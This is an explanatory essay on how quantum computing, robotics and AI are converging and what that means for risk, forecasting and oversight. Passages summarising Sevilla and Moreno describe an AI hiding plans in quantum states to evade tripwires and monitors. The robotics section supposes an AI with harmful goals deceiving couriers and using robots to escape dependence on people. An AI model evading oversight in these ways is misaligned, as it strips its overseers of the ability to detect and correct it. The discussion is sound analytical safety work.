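# Quantum computing, robotics and AI advancing together: effects on risk, forecasting and oversight

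## What the three technologies are and what "convergence" means

Quantum computing, robotics and artificial intelligence are fields of engineering with largely separate histories. A quantum computer calculates with the physical states of single atoms, tiny circuits or particles of light, and for a few kinds of problem it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary ("classical") computer. A robot senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Artificial intelligence today mostly means machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. All three have advanced quickly since about 2020, and governments, consultancies and researchers often describe them as "converging", usually suggesting that together they speed up progress and create dangers that none of them has alone. How true this is depends on what connects the three fields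 and on what people mean by "converging".

### Qubits and their errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. This is written as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the superposition. Two qubits have four amplitudes (for 00, 01, 10 and 11), three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. Qubits can also be entangled, which means they share a state that cannot be fully described one qubit at a time.

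Measuring n qubits yields only n bits, so a quantum computer that held every possible answer in superposition would return one of them at random. NIST's *Quantum Computing Explained*, an introduction from the US standards institute, warns against the idea that the machine tries every answer at once and returns the right one. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel (amplitudes can be negative) before anyone measures. Researchers know how to do this for rather few problems. One is simulating molecules and materials. The most famous is factoring large numbers, for which Peter Shor published a method in 1994. Much of today's encryption relies on factoring being hard.

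The hardware is also unreliable. NIST estimated in March 2025 that the best machines make roughly one error per thousand operations, compared with one per quintillion for a classical computer. Caltech physicist John Preskill (2026) says today's machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations and are increasingly useful for science, but have limited commercial value.

The remedy is error correction, which spreads the information of one logical qubit over several physical qubits, the individual atoms or circuits in the machine. Measuring these data qubits directly would destroy the superposition, so helper qubits record whether groups of them are still in the right relation to one another. Classical software called a decoder then works out which error most likely occurred. The helper qubits make errors too, so error correction helps only if the hardware's error rate is already low enough.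 In the usual approximation, the logical error rate is proportional to (p/p₀)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, p₀ is a threshold, and d is the "distance" of the code, a measure of its size. A distance-3 code can correct any single error, and a distance-5 code any two. If p is a tenth of the threshold, each step from one odd distance to the next cuts the logical error rate tenfold. If p is above the threshold, a bigger code raises the logical error rate.

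*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported a 101-qubit memory that operated below the threshold. Errors fell by a factor of 2.14 with each increase in code size, down to 0.143% per round of checking. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reported a factor of about 12 on Helios, a trapped-ion machine built by the company Quantinuum. Their logical qubit used 13, 37 and then 73 physical qubits, including helper qubits, and failed about 550, 38 and 5 times per million rounds. The last figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, with error bars from 3 to 9 per million. The record is also for storing a qubit; the researchers tested only a restricted type of logical operation, and only on the two smaller codes. Trapped ions are also slower, with a round probably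 taking a few milliseconds on Helios, judging by the decoder timings in the paper, compared with 1.1 microseconds on Google's chip.

The number of physical qubits needed to make one logical qubit varies greatly with the hardware and the error-correcting code. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Quantum Technologies* (2026) puts it at hundreds to thousands with current approaches. After the Helios result, Quantinuum estimated that 30,000 trapped ions could support 100 logical qubits, while a competing superconducting design would need about 900,000 physical qubits, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. This is a company's estimate of its own prospects. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), a different code on Helios held two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, not counting helper qubits. A headline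 qubit count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to physical or logical qubits.

### What a speedup saves

Suppose the best classical method for a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the problem. A quadratic speedup reduces this to its square root, 2^(n/2), and an exponential speedup reduces it to something like n³. For illustration, suppose n is 60 and the classical machine performs a billion steps a second. The quantum machine performs only ten thousand, because error-corrected operations are slow. Both speeds are round figures. The classical machine needs about 37 years. The quantum machine needs about 30 hours with the quadratic speedup and 22 seconds with the exponential one.

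With the quadratic speedup, the quantum machine takes 30 hours, only slightly less than the 32 hours that 10,000 classical processors would need if they shared the work. If n doubles to 120, the quantum machine still finishes in three minutes with the exponential speedup, but takes more than three million years with the quadratic one.

Better engineering does not turn one kind of speedup into the other. Mathematicians have proved that a quantum computer can offer at most a quadratic speedup for blind search through an unsorted list, whereas factoring has a hidden structure that Shor's method exploits. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports an apparent consensus that any quantum speedup will be polynomial for many problems, a category that includes quadratic speedups. It adds that improvements in classical hardware may deliver gains of similar size sooner.

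A quantum computer might save memory and data as well as time. To describe 50 entangled qubits in full, a classical computer must store 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, which take up about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Data here means the number of examples a learning program needs, or the number of copies of a quantum state that an experimenter has to prepare and measure. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) rightly treats shorter running time and smaller data needs as separate possible benefits, because a method that needs few examples can still require an impractical amount of computing to use them.

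A quantum computer has a "quantum advantage" on a task when it needs less time, memory or data than any classical computer, or than the best known classical method. Readers need to check which resource and which comparison a claim of advantage involves. For example, IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run a computation on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. The claimed advantage is in time, compared with leading classical simulation methods, on a benchmark built to be hard to simulate. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reserves the term for useful problems, and wrote in January 2026 that no quantum computer had yet shown an advantage on one.

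### How AI models and robots work

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, is a neural network. It consists of a long chain of simple arithmetic in which many adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how an input becomes an output. Training changes the weights to reduce the average error on a set of examples. The goal is low error on new examples since, as Chang and Cerezo point out, a look-up table would score perfectly on the old ones. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they feed the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have it predict the next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable, and the process continues for trillions of tokens. In post-training, they show the network examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks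 and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Robots do not need AI. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or the world and produce physical effects. Its examples of robots without AI include early robotic vacuum cleaners and surgical instruments that a doctor steers. It counts drones and self-driving cars as robots, but the leading international robotics association does not, according to *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two statistics on "robots" may therefore not cover the same machines.

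A robot foundation model is a large neural network that outputs a robot's actions. Suppose the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf. Software cuts the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction, and often with the current angles of the robot's joints. The network processes all these lists together, much as a language model processes a sentence, so it can connect the word "cup" with the patches that show the cup. It then outputs the robot's next movement instead of the next word. Some designs encode the movement as tokens, each standing for a small shift of the hand, a turn of the wrist or a change in the grip. Others produce a short sequence of continuous commands. A conventional controller converts the output into power for the motors. The cameras then record the changed scene and the cycle repeats, typically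 several times a second.

Developers often take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on "episodes", which are complete recordings of a robot attempting a task. In many episodes a person steered the robot by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce that person's movements. These recordings are expensive to make. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review put the largest robot datasets at about a million episodes, compared with about 15 trillion tokens for one of Meta's Llama language models. Episodes and tokens are not equivalent, since one episode holds many images and movements, but robot data is still scarce, which is one reason advances in language models do not automatically carry over to robots.

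### Three meanings of "convergence"

"Convergence" has long been a term in technology policy. A 2002 American report applied it to nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and the World Economic Forum has built a framework around it. In practice, people use it to mean three different things.

Sometimes "convergence" means only that the technologies are advancing at the same time. In 2026 Quantinuum reduced the error rate of its logical qubits, and, as VerWey notes, humanoid robots could complete half marathons. There is no sign that either achievement contributed to the other.

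"Convergence" sometimes means combining technologies in one product. A robot that takes spoken orders may contain a language model, a vision model and a mechanical arm, and it can do things that none of these parts can do alone.

Convergence can also mean mutual acceleration, where progress in one field speeds up progress in another. VerWey sketches a possible case: better AI models make robots more capable, the prospect of selling these robots attracts investment, the investment pays for better hardware, and the better hardware collects better data for training AI. That would be a closed loop. If AI sped up robotics but robotics didn't speed up AI, the link would be one-way, and the acceleration would last only as long as AI kept improving. VerWey writes that recent advances suggest such a loop, and also reports that new installations of industrial robots fell worldwide between 2023 and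 2024.

The distinction matters for risk. Let Q, A and R stand for the expected harm in a year from quantum computers, AI systems and robots. If nothing connects the three, the total is Q + A + R, however fast each of them grows. Simultaneous progress may well overload the officials who have to deal with it, but so would progress in any three busy fields, even if one of them were new pesticides. The problem in that case is that there are too few officials.

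Combining AI and robotics creates risks that neither has alone. For example, the wording of a printed sign might mislead an AI model about what its user wants. A chatbot that reads a photograph of the sign would give a bad answer, and a traditional factory arm cannot read it at all. A robot that runs on the model, however, could swing its arm at a bystander because of the sign.

Acceleration changes the overall risk by changing when dangers and defences arrive. In an invented example, a dangerous use of some technology is ten years away and the defence against it will take eight. If AI brings the danger forward to year six but does not speed up the defence, people are exposed for two years, although no new kind of harm has appeared. AI could just as well speed up the defence, which would lower the risk. Simultaneous progress alone has neither effect, so it seems best to keep the word "convergence"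 for combination and acceleration.

### Risk profiles and the possible links

A risk profile breaks the vague phrase "more risk" into components. For a faulty software update to a fleet of delivery robots, the kinds of harm include injuries and damaged goods. Likelihood is the chance of such an update in a given year, and severity is how many people it hurts and how badly. Speed is how fast the harm spreads. An update can reach every robot within hours, while worn bearings disable them one at a time. Detectability is the chance that someone notices the fault at all, or in time to step in. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the result, which is possible for the software but not for a serious injury. One component can improve while another worsens. For example, a manufacturer that tests every update centrally probably makes faults rarer, but any fault it misses affects the whole fleet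 at once.

Five links between the three technologies could alter such a profile:

- Quantum to AI: quantum computers might train or run some machine-learning models with less time, memory or data than classical computers need.
- AI to quantum: machine learning might help engineers build quantum computers, for instance by serving as a decoder, as two neural networks did in the experiments of Lavasani and colleagues.
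- Quantum to the security of both others: a code-breaking quantum computer, one large and reliable enough to defeat the public-key encryption in wide use today, could expose the confidential traffic of AI companies and let an attacker forge the digital signatures that protect robots from false software.
- AI to robots: networks trained on images, language and movement might give robots transfer, the ability to handle objects, places and tasks that were not in their training.
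- Robots to AI: robots might gather physical data for training, build and maintain the factories and data centres that AI depends on, and give AI systems a means of acting in the physical world.

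## Three views of what the combination does to risk

Writers who worry about quantum computing, robotics and AI together disagree about where the risk comes from. Some think that combining the technologies multiplies risk. Others think that AI accounts for nearly all of the danger and that quantum computing adds very little. A third view is that robots are the addition that matters, because they let AI act in the physical world and could eventually make it independent of human labour. These views overlap, since someone can dismiss the risk from quantum computers and still worry about robots.

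### The combination multiplies risk

The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) describes in detail a cycle of combination, convergence and compounding. Combination means putting complementary technologies together. The Forum uses "convergence" more narrowly than most writers do, to mean that the resulting product lets firms enter industries that used to be separate. For example, Chinese makers of drones, phones and electric cars have turned their batteries, sensors and navigation software to humanoid robots. Compounding follows when wider use lowers costs and attracts investment, which makes further combinations possible. One of the Forum's hypothetical examples is a closed loop within a single delivery company that uses AI-guided robots. The company's costs fall as it deploys more robots, and the data they collect improve the AI, which makes the company more efficient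 again.

The sequel, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026), treats the three processes as running in parallel and covers bottlenecks in more detail. For instance, lighter materials and better chemistry made lithium-ion batteries practical, and then overheating, charging speed and the supply of critical materials became the bottlenecks. The Forum says that when several technologies build on one another, several bottlenecks can shift at once, and they tend to shift faster.

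This suggests a stronger argument about risk than any the Forum makes. Governments often control a dangerous activity at its bottleneck, for instance by licensing the few experts who can do it or monitoring the few machines that make it possible. If a combination of technologies removes the bottleneck, the control is lost too, even though no one decided to give it up.

Both reports, however, are mostly about business opportunity. The World Economic Forum produced them with the consultancy Capgemini, and the 2025 edition draws on a survey of 2,000 senior executives. In the 2026 edition, lead authors Damati and Kuang thank a working group made up largely of company executives and investors. The Forum writes in its 2026 summary that combinations change where "value, power and risk sit", but the examples concern which firms gain and which production constraints ease.

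The reports also don't show that combining technologies usually speeds up progress. The World Economic Forum started with 238 component technologies, which could form 28,203 pairs, and narrowed them down to 23 patterns of combination. It picked patterns with established applications and recent breakthroughs, so the list can't be used to estimate how often combinations work. The Forum acknowledges that many combinations produce nothing meaningful. In the preface to the 2026 edition, it also notes that electric vehicles appeared in the late 19th century and then stalled for decades, partly because there was no network of factories, chargers and repair shops to support them.

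*Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter in the OECD's outlook on science and innovation, has more on governance. It distinguishes "co-evolution", in which technologies develop together and push each other forward, from "fusion", in which whole disciplines merge into a new field. Co-evolution is the same as mutual acceleration. The OECD's examples are that better hardware makes AI more powerful and that 5G networks carry AI services faster and further. As described, both effects benefit only AI, so they do not yet amount to a loop.

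The OECD's best evidence comes from biology. At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, an autonomous AI-driven system engineered proteins three to six times faster than the university's human researchers. The OECD says this efficiency also makes misuse, such as engineering a virus, more worrying. It adds that replacing people with AI and robots removes occasions for someone to exercise judgement, check quality or take responsibility. With the combination, a possible harm develops faster and people are less likely to notice it in time. This is a real example of what the first view predicts, but it involves AI, automation and biology, not quantum computing. The OECD calls the possibility of quantum computers improving AI "largely theoretical". Most of the chapter is about how governments can promote convergence.

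Writers on military security are more pessimistic. Vestergaard (2025), in *A Critical Juncture*, stresses that several technologies with both civilian and military uses are maturing at once. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Impacts of AI Technological Convergence on International Security* (2025), a report on a 2024 conference session, describes technologies that influence one another's development and become hybrid systems. According to *Entangled Frontiers* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), AI increasingly helps quantum research, and researchers expect quantum technologies to improve AI in turn. UNIDIR warns that the resulting systems could make military AI less predictable and harder to understand, and could make it harder to hold anyone accountable for what it does, although it says the relevant applications are still largely conceptual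 or at an early stage.

In *Homo HURAQUS 2050 and the Disruptive Techno-Convergence Era*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher and strategist Nayef Al-Rodhan argues that the combination could weaken deterrence, which depends on states being able to predict one another's behaviour, see what is happening and tell who is responsible. Quantum computing threatens the encryption of classified networks, AI can fake signals or fool surveillance, and autonomous weapons can escalate a confrontation before people react. Each undermines a different safeguard, and an adversary could use them in the same crisis.

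A hypothetical example shows why this might matter so much. Suppose three safeguards can keep a false alarm from starting a war: a second sensor, a secure line to the other government, and an officer with time to think. Each fails in one crisis out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one crisis out of a thousand. If whatever disables one always disables the other two, all three fail together in one crisis out of ten. That makes joint failure a hundred times more likely, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before.

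The Marconi Society, a communications technology non-profit, applies this kind of reasoning to all three technologies in its *Emerging AI and Convergence Risks*. It describes quantum computing, or other fast hardware, as an amplifier for AI, and robots as the channel through which AI acts physically. Even if each field has adequate safety rules, the combination could behave in ways that no single regulator expects. The Society also says that nobody monitors how such systems interact worldwide. However, its most concrete example, AI-driven currency trading that drains money from weaker economies, involves neither quantum computers nor robots. The example supports the idea that interactions between AI systems are dangerous, which someone concerned only with AI could also accept.

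### AI is what matters, and quantum computing hardly changes the picture

Even writers who emphasise convergence put AI at the centre. The World Economic Forum calls AI the "connective tissue" of convergence and places it at the product stage, but places quantum computing at the earliest, experimental stage. If most of the influence runs from AI to the other technologies, and quantum computing has only a weak effect on AI, it seems reasonable to concentrate on AI.

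The most careful argument for setting quantum computing aside comes from Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Jaime Sevilla was then a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Pablo Moreno was a doctoral student in quantum computing. The two had disagreed about whether existing alignment research would still be useful if advanced AI ran on quantum computers. They reduced the relevant physics to three heuristics:

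- Quantum speedup: a quantum computer is at least as powerful as a classical one, and at most exponentially faster. In the notation of complexity theory, BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ EXP. These are the problems that a classical computer using random numbers can solve efficiently, those that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, and those that a classical computer can solve in exponential time. The usual gain is only quadratic.
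- Quantum obfuscation: nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it runs. Physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state disturbs it. Reconstructing a state of n qubits from repeated runs takes a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. For 50 qubits, at a million runs a second, this comes to something like 36 years.
- Quantum isolation: a quantum computer cannot interact with the outside world without at least part of its state becoming classical.

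Sevilla and Moreno's main argument rests on the speedup heuristic. Research on a problem tends to move from a precise formulation to a theoretical solution, then an inefficient one, and finally a practical one. In chess, this took from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper to the defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. Quantum computing has helped with the later stages by solving problems faster once they had been formulated. Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which it had supplied a precise formulation, which they thought alignment lacked. They therefore expected quantum computing to bring a "compute overhang", the equivalent of a sudden surplus of processing power, without a similar surplus of insight.

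The same heuristic lets alignment researchers treat a quantum computer as a very fast black box. If an AI system's goals are well designed, they should remain so when it runs faster. Whether or not anyone builds a quantum computer, Sevilla and Moreno would not call a system safe if its safety depended on not getting exponentially more computing power.

This reasoning works less well for active oversight, where people monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong. Sevilla and Moreno found four possible exceptions there.

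A tripwire is a mechanism that detects or blocks a system's attempts to tamper with its own reward, the score it is trained to maximise. A tripwire that depends on reading the system's internal state might fail if part of that state is quantum. An ordinary AI system could also hide its plans by encrypting them, but encryption that serves no purpose in its work would look suspicious. Information held in superposition would look less suspicious, because it might simply be part of a fast calculation. Sevilla and Moreno suggest that designers might put the tripwire inside the quantum computation, as an extra qubit that flags forbidden states and freezes them.

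Adversarial blinding means preventing a system from working out how its reward is produced, so that it cannot cheat. Quantum computing could help overseers do this. Quantum computers can efficiently generate some patterns of random outcomes that classical computers cannot, and a reward based on such a pattern might be hard for a classical AI system to predict or manipulate.

Informed oversight requires a verifier that can check a more powerful system without needing ever more resources. A verifier with a quantum computer could quickly perform some checks that would take a classical system exponential time. This works only if the system under inspection has no quantum computer, and Sevilla and Moreno were unsure whether anyone could guarantee that.

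Avoiding side effects means detecting and preventing unexpected influence on the world. A quantum system loses some of its superposition when it interacts with its surroundings, but an overseer can't easily use this loss to detect side effects. Measuring the system to look for the loss causes it, and part of the state may have been classical all along. Nor does the loss make a quantum system easier to confine, because a program that gives up some of its superposition can still send a message out.

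One reply to the article was that it concentrated too much on reading a computer's internal state, and should instead ask how machine learning might change if quantum hardware made some kinds of optimisation much faster. The pair agreed that the design of a system's incentives matters more than the state of the hardware, but held to their conclusion. They thought faster computing would mostly change timelines. They were also sceptical of speedups better than quadratic, and noted that using many machines in parallel reduces the advantage of even a quadratic speedup. A hundred classical computers can search a list a hundred times faster than one, but a hundred quantum computers, each searching a hundredth of the list, are only ten times faster than one, because quantum search time grows with the square root of the list's length.

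The argument has held up fairly well, but some of its premises are out of date. In 2019 most alignment research was about designing incentives, which was one reason Sevilla and Moreno gave the four exceptions little weight. Monitoring AI systems and studying the inside of neural networks have since become much larger parts of the field, so quantum obfuscation would affect more of today's research if anyone ran an important AI model on a quantum computer. Much recent progress in alignment has also come from experiments on existing models, which makes it less clear that precise formulation is the main obstacle, though the black-box argument does not depend on that claim.

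The paper's scope is also narrower than the general view that quantum computing hardly matters. Sevilla and Moreno mention code-breaking as a use of quantum computers but do not examine its effect on the security of AI systems. They leave open whether reliable quantum computers will arrive before very advanced AI, whether quantum simulation of materials could lead to better classical chips, and whether control of AI might become more concentrated if only a few organisations own quantum machines. They also worry that cheap computing power could favour brute-force methods that are harder to understand. Quantum computing could change the risk in all these ways even if it acts only as an accelerator.

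### Robots are the addition that counts

The case for focusing on robots is that they could remove a human check on AI systems. Today an AI system can write instructions, pay a contractor or deceive a courier, but a person usually has to do the physical work, and that person may refuse, ask questions or call the police. A quantum computer does not remove this check, because it returns strings of bits that somebody still has to act on. A capable robot could act on its own, which is why the Marconi Society sees robotics as the channel for physical action and Al-Rodhan worries about humanoid robots in homes, hospitals and armies.

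AI also depends on people to staff data centres, generate electricity, and make and replace chips. This gives them leverage, because they can stop working or shut the systems down. It also gives an AI system with harmful goals a reason not to hurt the people who keep it running. If robots could do all of this work, both protections would weaken. That would be a change in kind, whereas a faster computer mostly adds to the computing power AI developers already have.

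AI would need far more robots to become independent of people than to gain some physical reach. A single machine in a laboratory gives it some reach. Independence requires robots that can do practically every job in the supply chain, since a power station can stop if one specialised repair isn't done. If robots did 99% of the necessary jobs, AI would still depend on the people who did the remaining 1%, and those people might have strong bargaining power.

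The available numbers suggest that independence is a long way off. The World Economic Forum's 2025 report cites projections that annual shipments of humanoid robots will rise from 18,000 in 2025 to over a million by 2030, which means more than doubling every year. Even then, a year's production would be about one robot for every 3,000 workers in the world. The Forum also says that most industrial robots operate in tightly controlled surroundings and that improving them further brings diminishing returns. But it expects robots to build a larger share of new robots, and according to the industrial explosion hypothesis, this could make physical output grow ever faster.

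Critics can reply that AI does not need robots to cause serious harm. It could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, and plenty of people will carry out physical tasks for money without asking why. This seems right, so robots would matter much less for a cyberattack than for dangers where the need for human cooperation is the main obstacle. It probably is the main obstacle for an AI system trying to survive without people.

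### A toy model of linked growth

Part of the disagreement is about growth, and a small model helps to separate it from the rest. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let A be the level of AI and B the level of a slower technology, such as quantum computing or robotics. A' and B' are the amounts by which they grow per year at a given moment:

A' = aA + bB

B' = cA + dB

Here a and d are the rates at which each technology grows by itself, c measures how much AI helps the slower technology, and b measures how much the slower technology helps AI. To find the long-run growth rate, suppose that both eventually grow at the same rate r. Then rA = aA + bB and rB = cA + dB. Eliminating A and B gives (r − a)(r − d) = bc, and the larger solution is

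r = [(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

Suppose that a is 1.0, which means that AI doubles about every eight months, and that d is 0.2, which means that the slower technology doubles about every three and a half years. The links then have the following effects:

| Links | b | c | Long-run rate of AI | Long-run rate of the slower technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| AI helps the slower technology | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
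| The slower technology helps AI | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Each helps the other a little | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Each helps the other a lot | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

A one-way link from AI raises the slower technology's growth rate towards 1.0 but does not change AI's own growth rate. If both technologies start at a level of 1, the slower one grows at a rate of 0.4 at first, about 0.7 after two years and 0.96 after five.

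Closing the loop with a weak link back to AI adds little. After ten years, AI is slightly less than twice as advanced as it would have been without the loop, and it would have reached that level by itself seven or eight months later. The loop makes a dramatic difference only if the product of b and c is large, so one strong link cannot make up for another that is close to zero.

With these numbers, AI's long-run growth rate rises only if the loop is closed. A one-way link to AI leaves it more advanced than it would otherwise be, by about 25% in the third row of the table, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. This result depends on AI being the faster of the two technologies. If AI were the slower one, a one-way link would also raise its long-run growth rate.

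The model is linear, so doubling the level of one technology doubles the help it gives to the other. People who speak of multiplied progress may mean something closer to A' = kAB, where k is a constant and each technology makes the other more productive. If B follows a similar equation, growth in the equations speeds up without limit. The model also leaves out bottlenecks, such as slow factory construction, which could hold AI back however much robots help with research. It keeps the links between technologies constant, although a quantum computer may be of no use to AI developers until it has thousands of logical qubits and of considerable use after that. Nobody can measure the level of AI on the same scale as the level of robotics, either. It would be unwise to read the model's rates as forecasts.

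### Where the views part

The three technologies will accelerate one another only if b and c in the toy model are both substantial. Sevilla and Moreno's scepticism about speedups implies a small b for quantum computing, which is compatible with a large c. A demonstration that a quantum computer cuts the cost of training a useful AI model would be strong evidence against their view, but the evidence on quantum learning is still some way from that. For robots, b depends on whether they can supply AI developers with data, chips or electricity more cheaply than human workers can.

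The growth model cannot be used to tell whether the harms combine or only add up, because a combination can be dangerous even if neither technology speeds up the other. It would help to look for hybrid dangers, which need two of the technologies at once, and for single events that could defeat several safeguards together. For example, if somebody breaks a robot's encryption with a quantum computer and the robot then accepts forged software, the danger is hybrid even if quantum computing has contributed nothing to progress in robotics. AI that designs better qubits strongly links two of the technologies, but this does not by itself create a hybrid danger.

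A one-way link may be enough to make it hard for institutions to keep up. If an agency takes three years to write a rule for the slower technology in the toy model, the technology advances by a factor of 1.8 in that time at the old rate of 0.2, but by a factor of 20 at a rate of 1.0. AI has not accelerated, so the people who regulate AI would see nothing unusual.

Opinions also differ on what goes wrong when several regulators share responsibility. The Marconi Society fears that some dangers will fall outside every regulator's remit. The OECD notes that a product combining AI and synthetic biology may come under several sets of rules at once, which could increase the burden on its developers. Both can happen, since a company may face three safety reviews of a product's parts and none of the whole. In its summary of the same outlook, the OECD recommends foresight, technology assessment and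 small policy experiments. This approach assumes that officials can recognise an important combination early. The UK Government's *Securing converged technologies* (2025), which drew on consultations with 20 experts, mostly from cyber security, found that such combinations are difficult to identify. *Negative Multiplicity*, a study from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, adds that rivalry between the United States, Russia and China, the speed of innovation and uncertainty about its effects all impede arms control for new military technologies. It is unclear whether governments that distrust one another could agree on limits for a combined system before they know what it can do.

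## Why quantum speedups for machine learning have been hard to find

In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) argues that quantum computers speed up only a narrow class of calculations. Neural networks do mostly linear algebra, the arithmetic of long lists and large tables of numbers, and he says it isn't clear that this belongs to that class, even though quantum mechanics is linear algebra too. Researchers have nonetheless designed quantum algorithms for many parts of machine learning. On paper, some are exponentially faster than any known classical method, but difficulties appear when they are applied to real data.

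### An exponential speedup with four conditions

Much of the optimism goes back to *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008). The problem is to solve Ax = b for x, where A is a known table (a matrix) with N rows and N columns, and b is a known list of N numbers. Many methods of fitting a model to data reduce to solving this equation. If a model predicts house prices from N features of each house, for example, x holds the weight of each feature. A classical computer needs at least N steps just to write x down. The quantum algorithm, usually called HHL after its inventors, takes a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N.

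HHL stores b in the amplitudes of log₂N qubits, so 40 qubits are enough for a trillion numbers. It then splits b into components along the eigenvectors of A, which are the directions in which multiplying by A only stretches or shrinks a list. To get the solution x, it divides each component by its eigenvalue, the factor by which A stretches or shrinks it. For example, if b is 0.6u + 0.8v, and A multiplies u by 1 and v by 0.5, then x is 0.6u + 1.6v.

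A standard quantum routine called phase estimation attaches a record of each component's eigenvalue to that component, and handles all the components at once because they are in superposition. HHL then rotates a helper qubit by an angle that depends on the eigenvalue, erases the record and measures the helper. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the other qubits are proportional to x. Otherwise, the computer has to try again.

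Leaving out constants and some slowly growing factors, the running time is

log(N) · s²κ²/ε

Here s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of A, κ (the condition number) is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the permitted error. Conjugate gradients, a good classical method, takes about N · s · √κ · log(1/ε) steps on a favourable class of matrices.

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay from 2015, lists four conditions that have to hold before HHL is exponentially faster.

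- The computer must be able to load b into its amplitudes quickly. If loading takes a number of steps proportional to N, or even to the square root of N, the exponential speedup is gone before the algorithm starts.
- The matrix must be sparse, which means that s is small, or have some other structure that lets the computer apply it efficiently.
- The matrix must be well-conditioned, which means that κ is small.
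- The user must not need all of x. Measuring the final state gives limited statistical information about x, such as the position of an unusually large entry. Learning one particular entry generally takes about N runs.

The condition number, κ, can determine whether the quantum or the classical algorithm needs fewer steps. Take a trillion equations with s = 10 and ε = 0.01. If κ is 100, the formulas give about 4 billion quantum steps and roughly 500 trillion classical ones. If κ is a million, the quantum computer needs about nine times as many steps as the classical one. In *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*, Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015) replaced the factor 1/ε in the quantum formula with a power of log(1/ε). This helps when another quantum routine will use the state directly, but less when the user wants a number, because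 estimating an average still takes many more measurements as the permitted error shrinks.

HHL's speedup is probably real in some cases. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be translated into a system of linear equations that HHL solves efficiently. A classical algorithm that was equally fast on all such systems could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which most experts consider impossible. But these systems are highly artificial, as Aaronson points out, and the speedup comes from the quantum algorithm encoded in them.

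When he wrote, Aaronson knew of only one attempt to work out a practical use of HHL from start to finish. Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse applied it to the scattering of electromagnetic waves by smooth objects. The matrix was sparse, its condition number seemed manageable, and they wanted only a few properties of the solution. They also avoided the loading problem because they could calculate all the input from a formula for the object's shape. But they couldn't rule out an equally fast classical method for the same restricted task. Machine learning is a harder case because its data, such as a million photographs, usually can't be calculated from a formula and has to be loaded.

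### Getting the data in

An algorithm that takes log N steps cannot read N numbers. Most quantum algorithms for machine learning therefore assume a quantum random-access memory, or QRAM. The memory takes an address i and returns the entry Tᵢ, written |i⟩|0⟩ → |i⟩|Tᵢ⟩. Given a superposition of all addresses, it returns a superposition that pairs each address with its entry.

The number of parts in an ordinary memory chip is also proportional to N, but a request for one entry switches only a few of them. The best-known design for QRAM, the "bucket brigade", is meant to imitate this. Its routers form a branching tree, and a request for a single address follows one path of log₂N routers from the root to a leaf. A request for a superposition of addresses, however, uses every path to some extent. The control electronics cannot detect which routers are needed without disturbing the state, so they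 have to send pulses to all of them. A memory with a billion entries therefore needs roughly a billion operations per request, though many of them may happen at the same time.

In *QRAM* (2023), Jaques and Rattew call this kind of memory active and make a strong argument against relying on it. A memory with a controller for every few qubits contains an enormous parallel classical computer, so its owner could reprogram the controllers to work on the original problem and might not need the qubits at all. Aaronson notes that a classical machine with one processor per stored number could solve linear equations in only about (log N)² steps. Jaques and Rattew proved that for a general class of linear algebra problems, most of the quantum advantage disappears if the memory is active.

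The alternative is a passive memory, which needs no outside control or energy once a request has begun. Correcting errors during the request would require intervention, so the memory's parts have to be almost free of noise. Jaques and Rattew examined every proposal they could find and concluded that passive memory that uses few resources was unlikely to work at large sizes.

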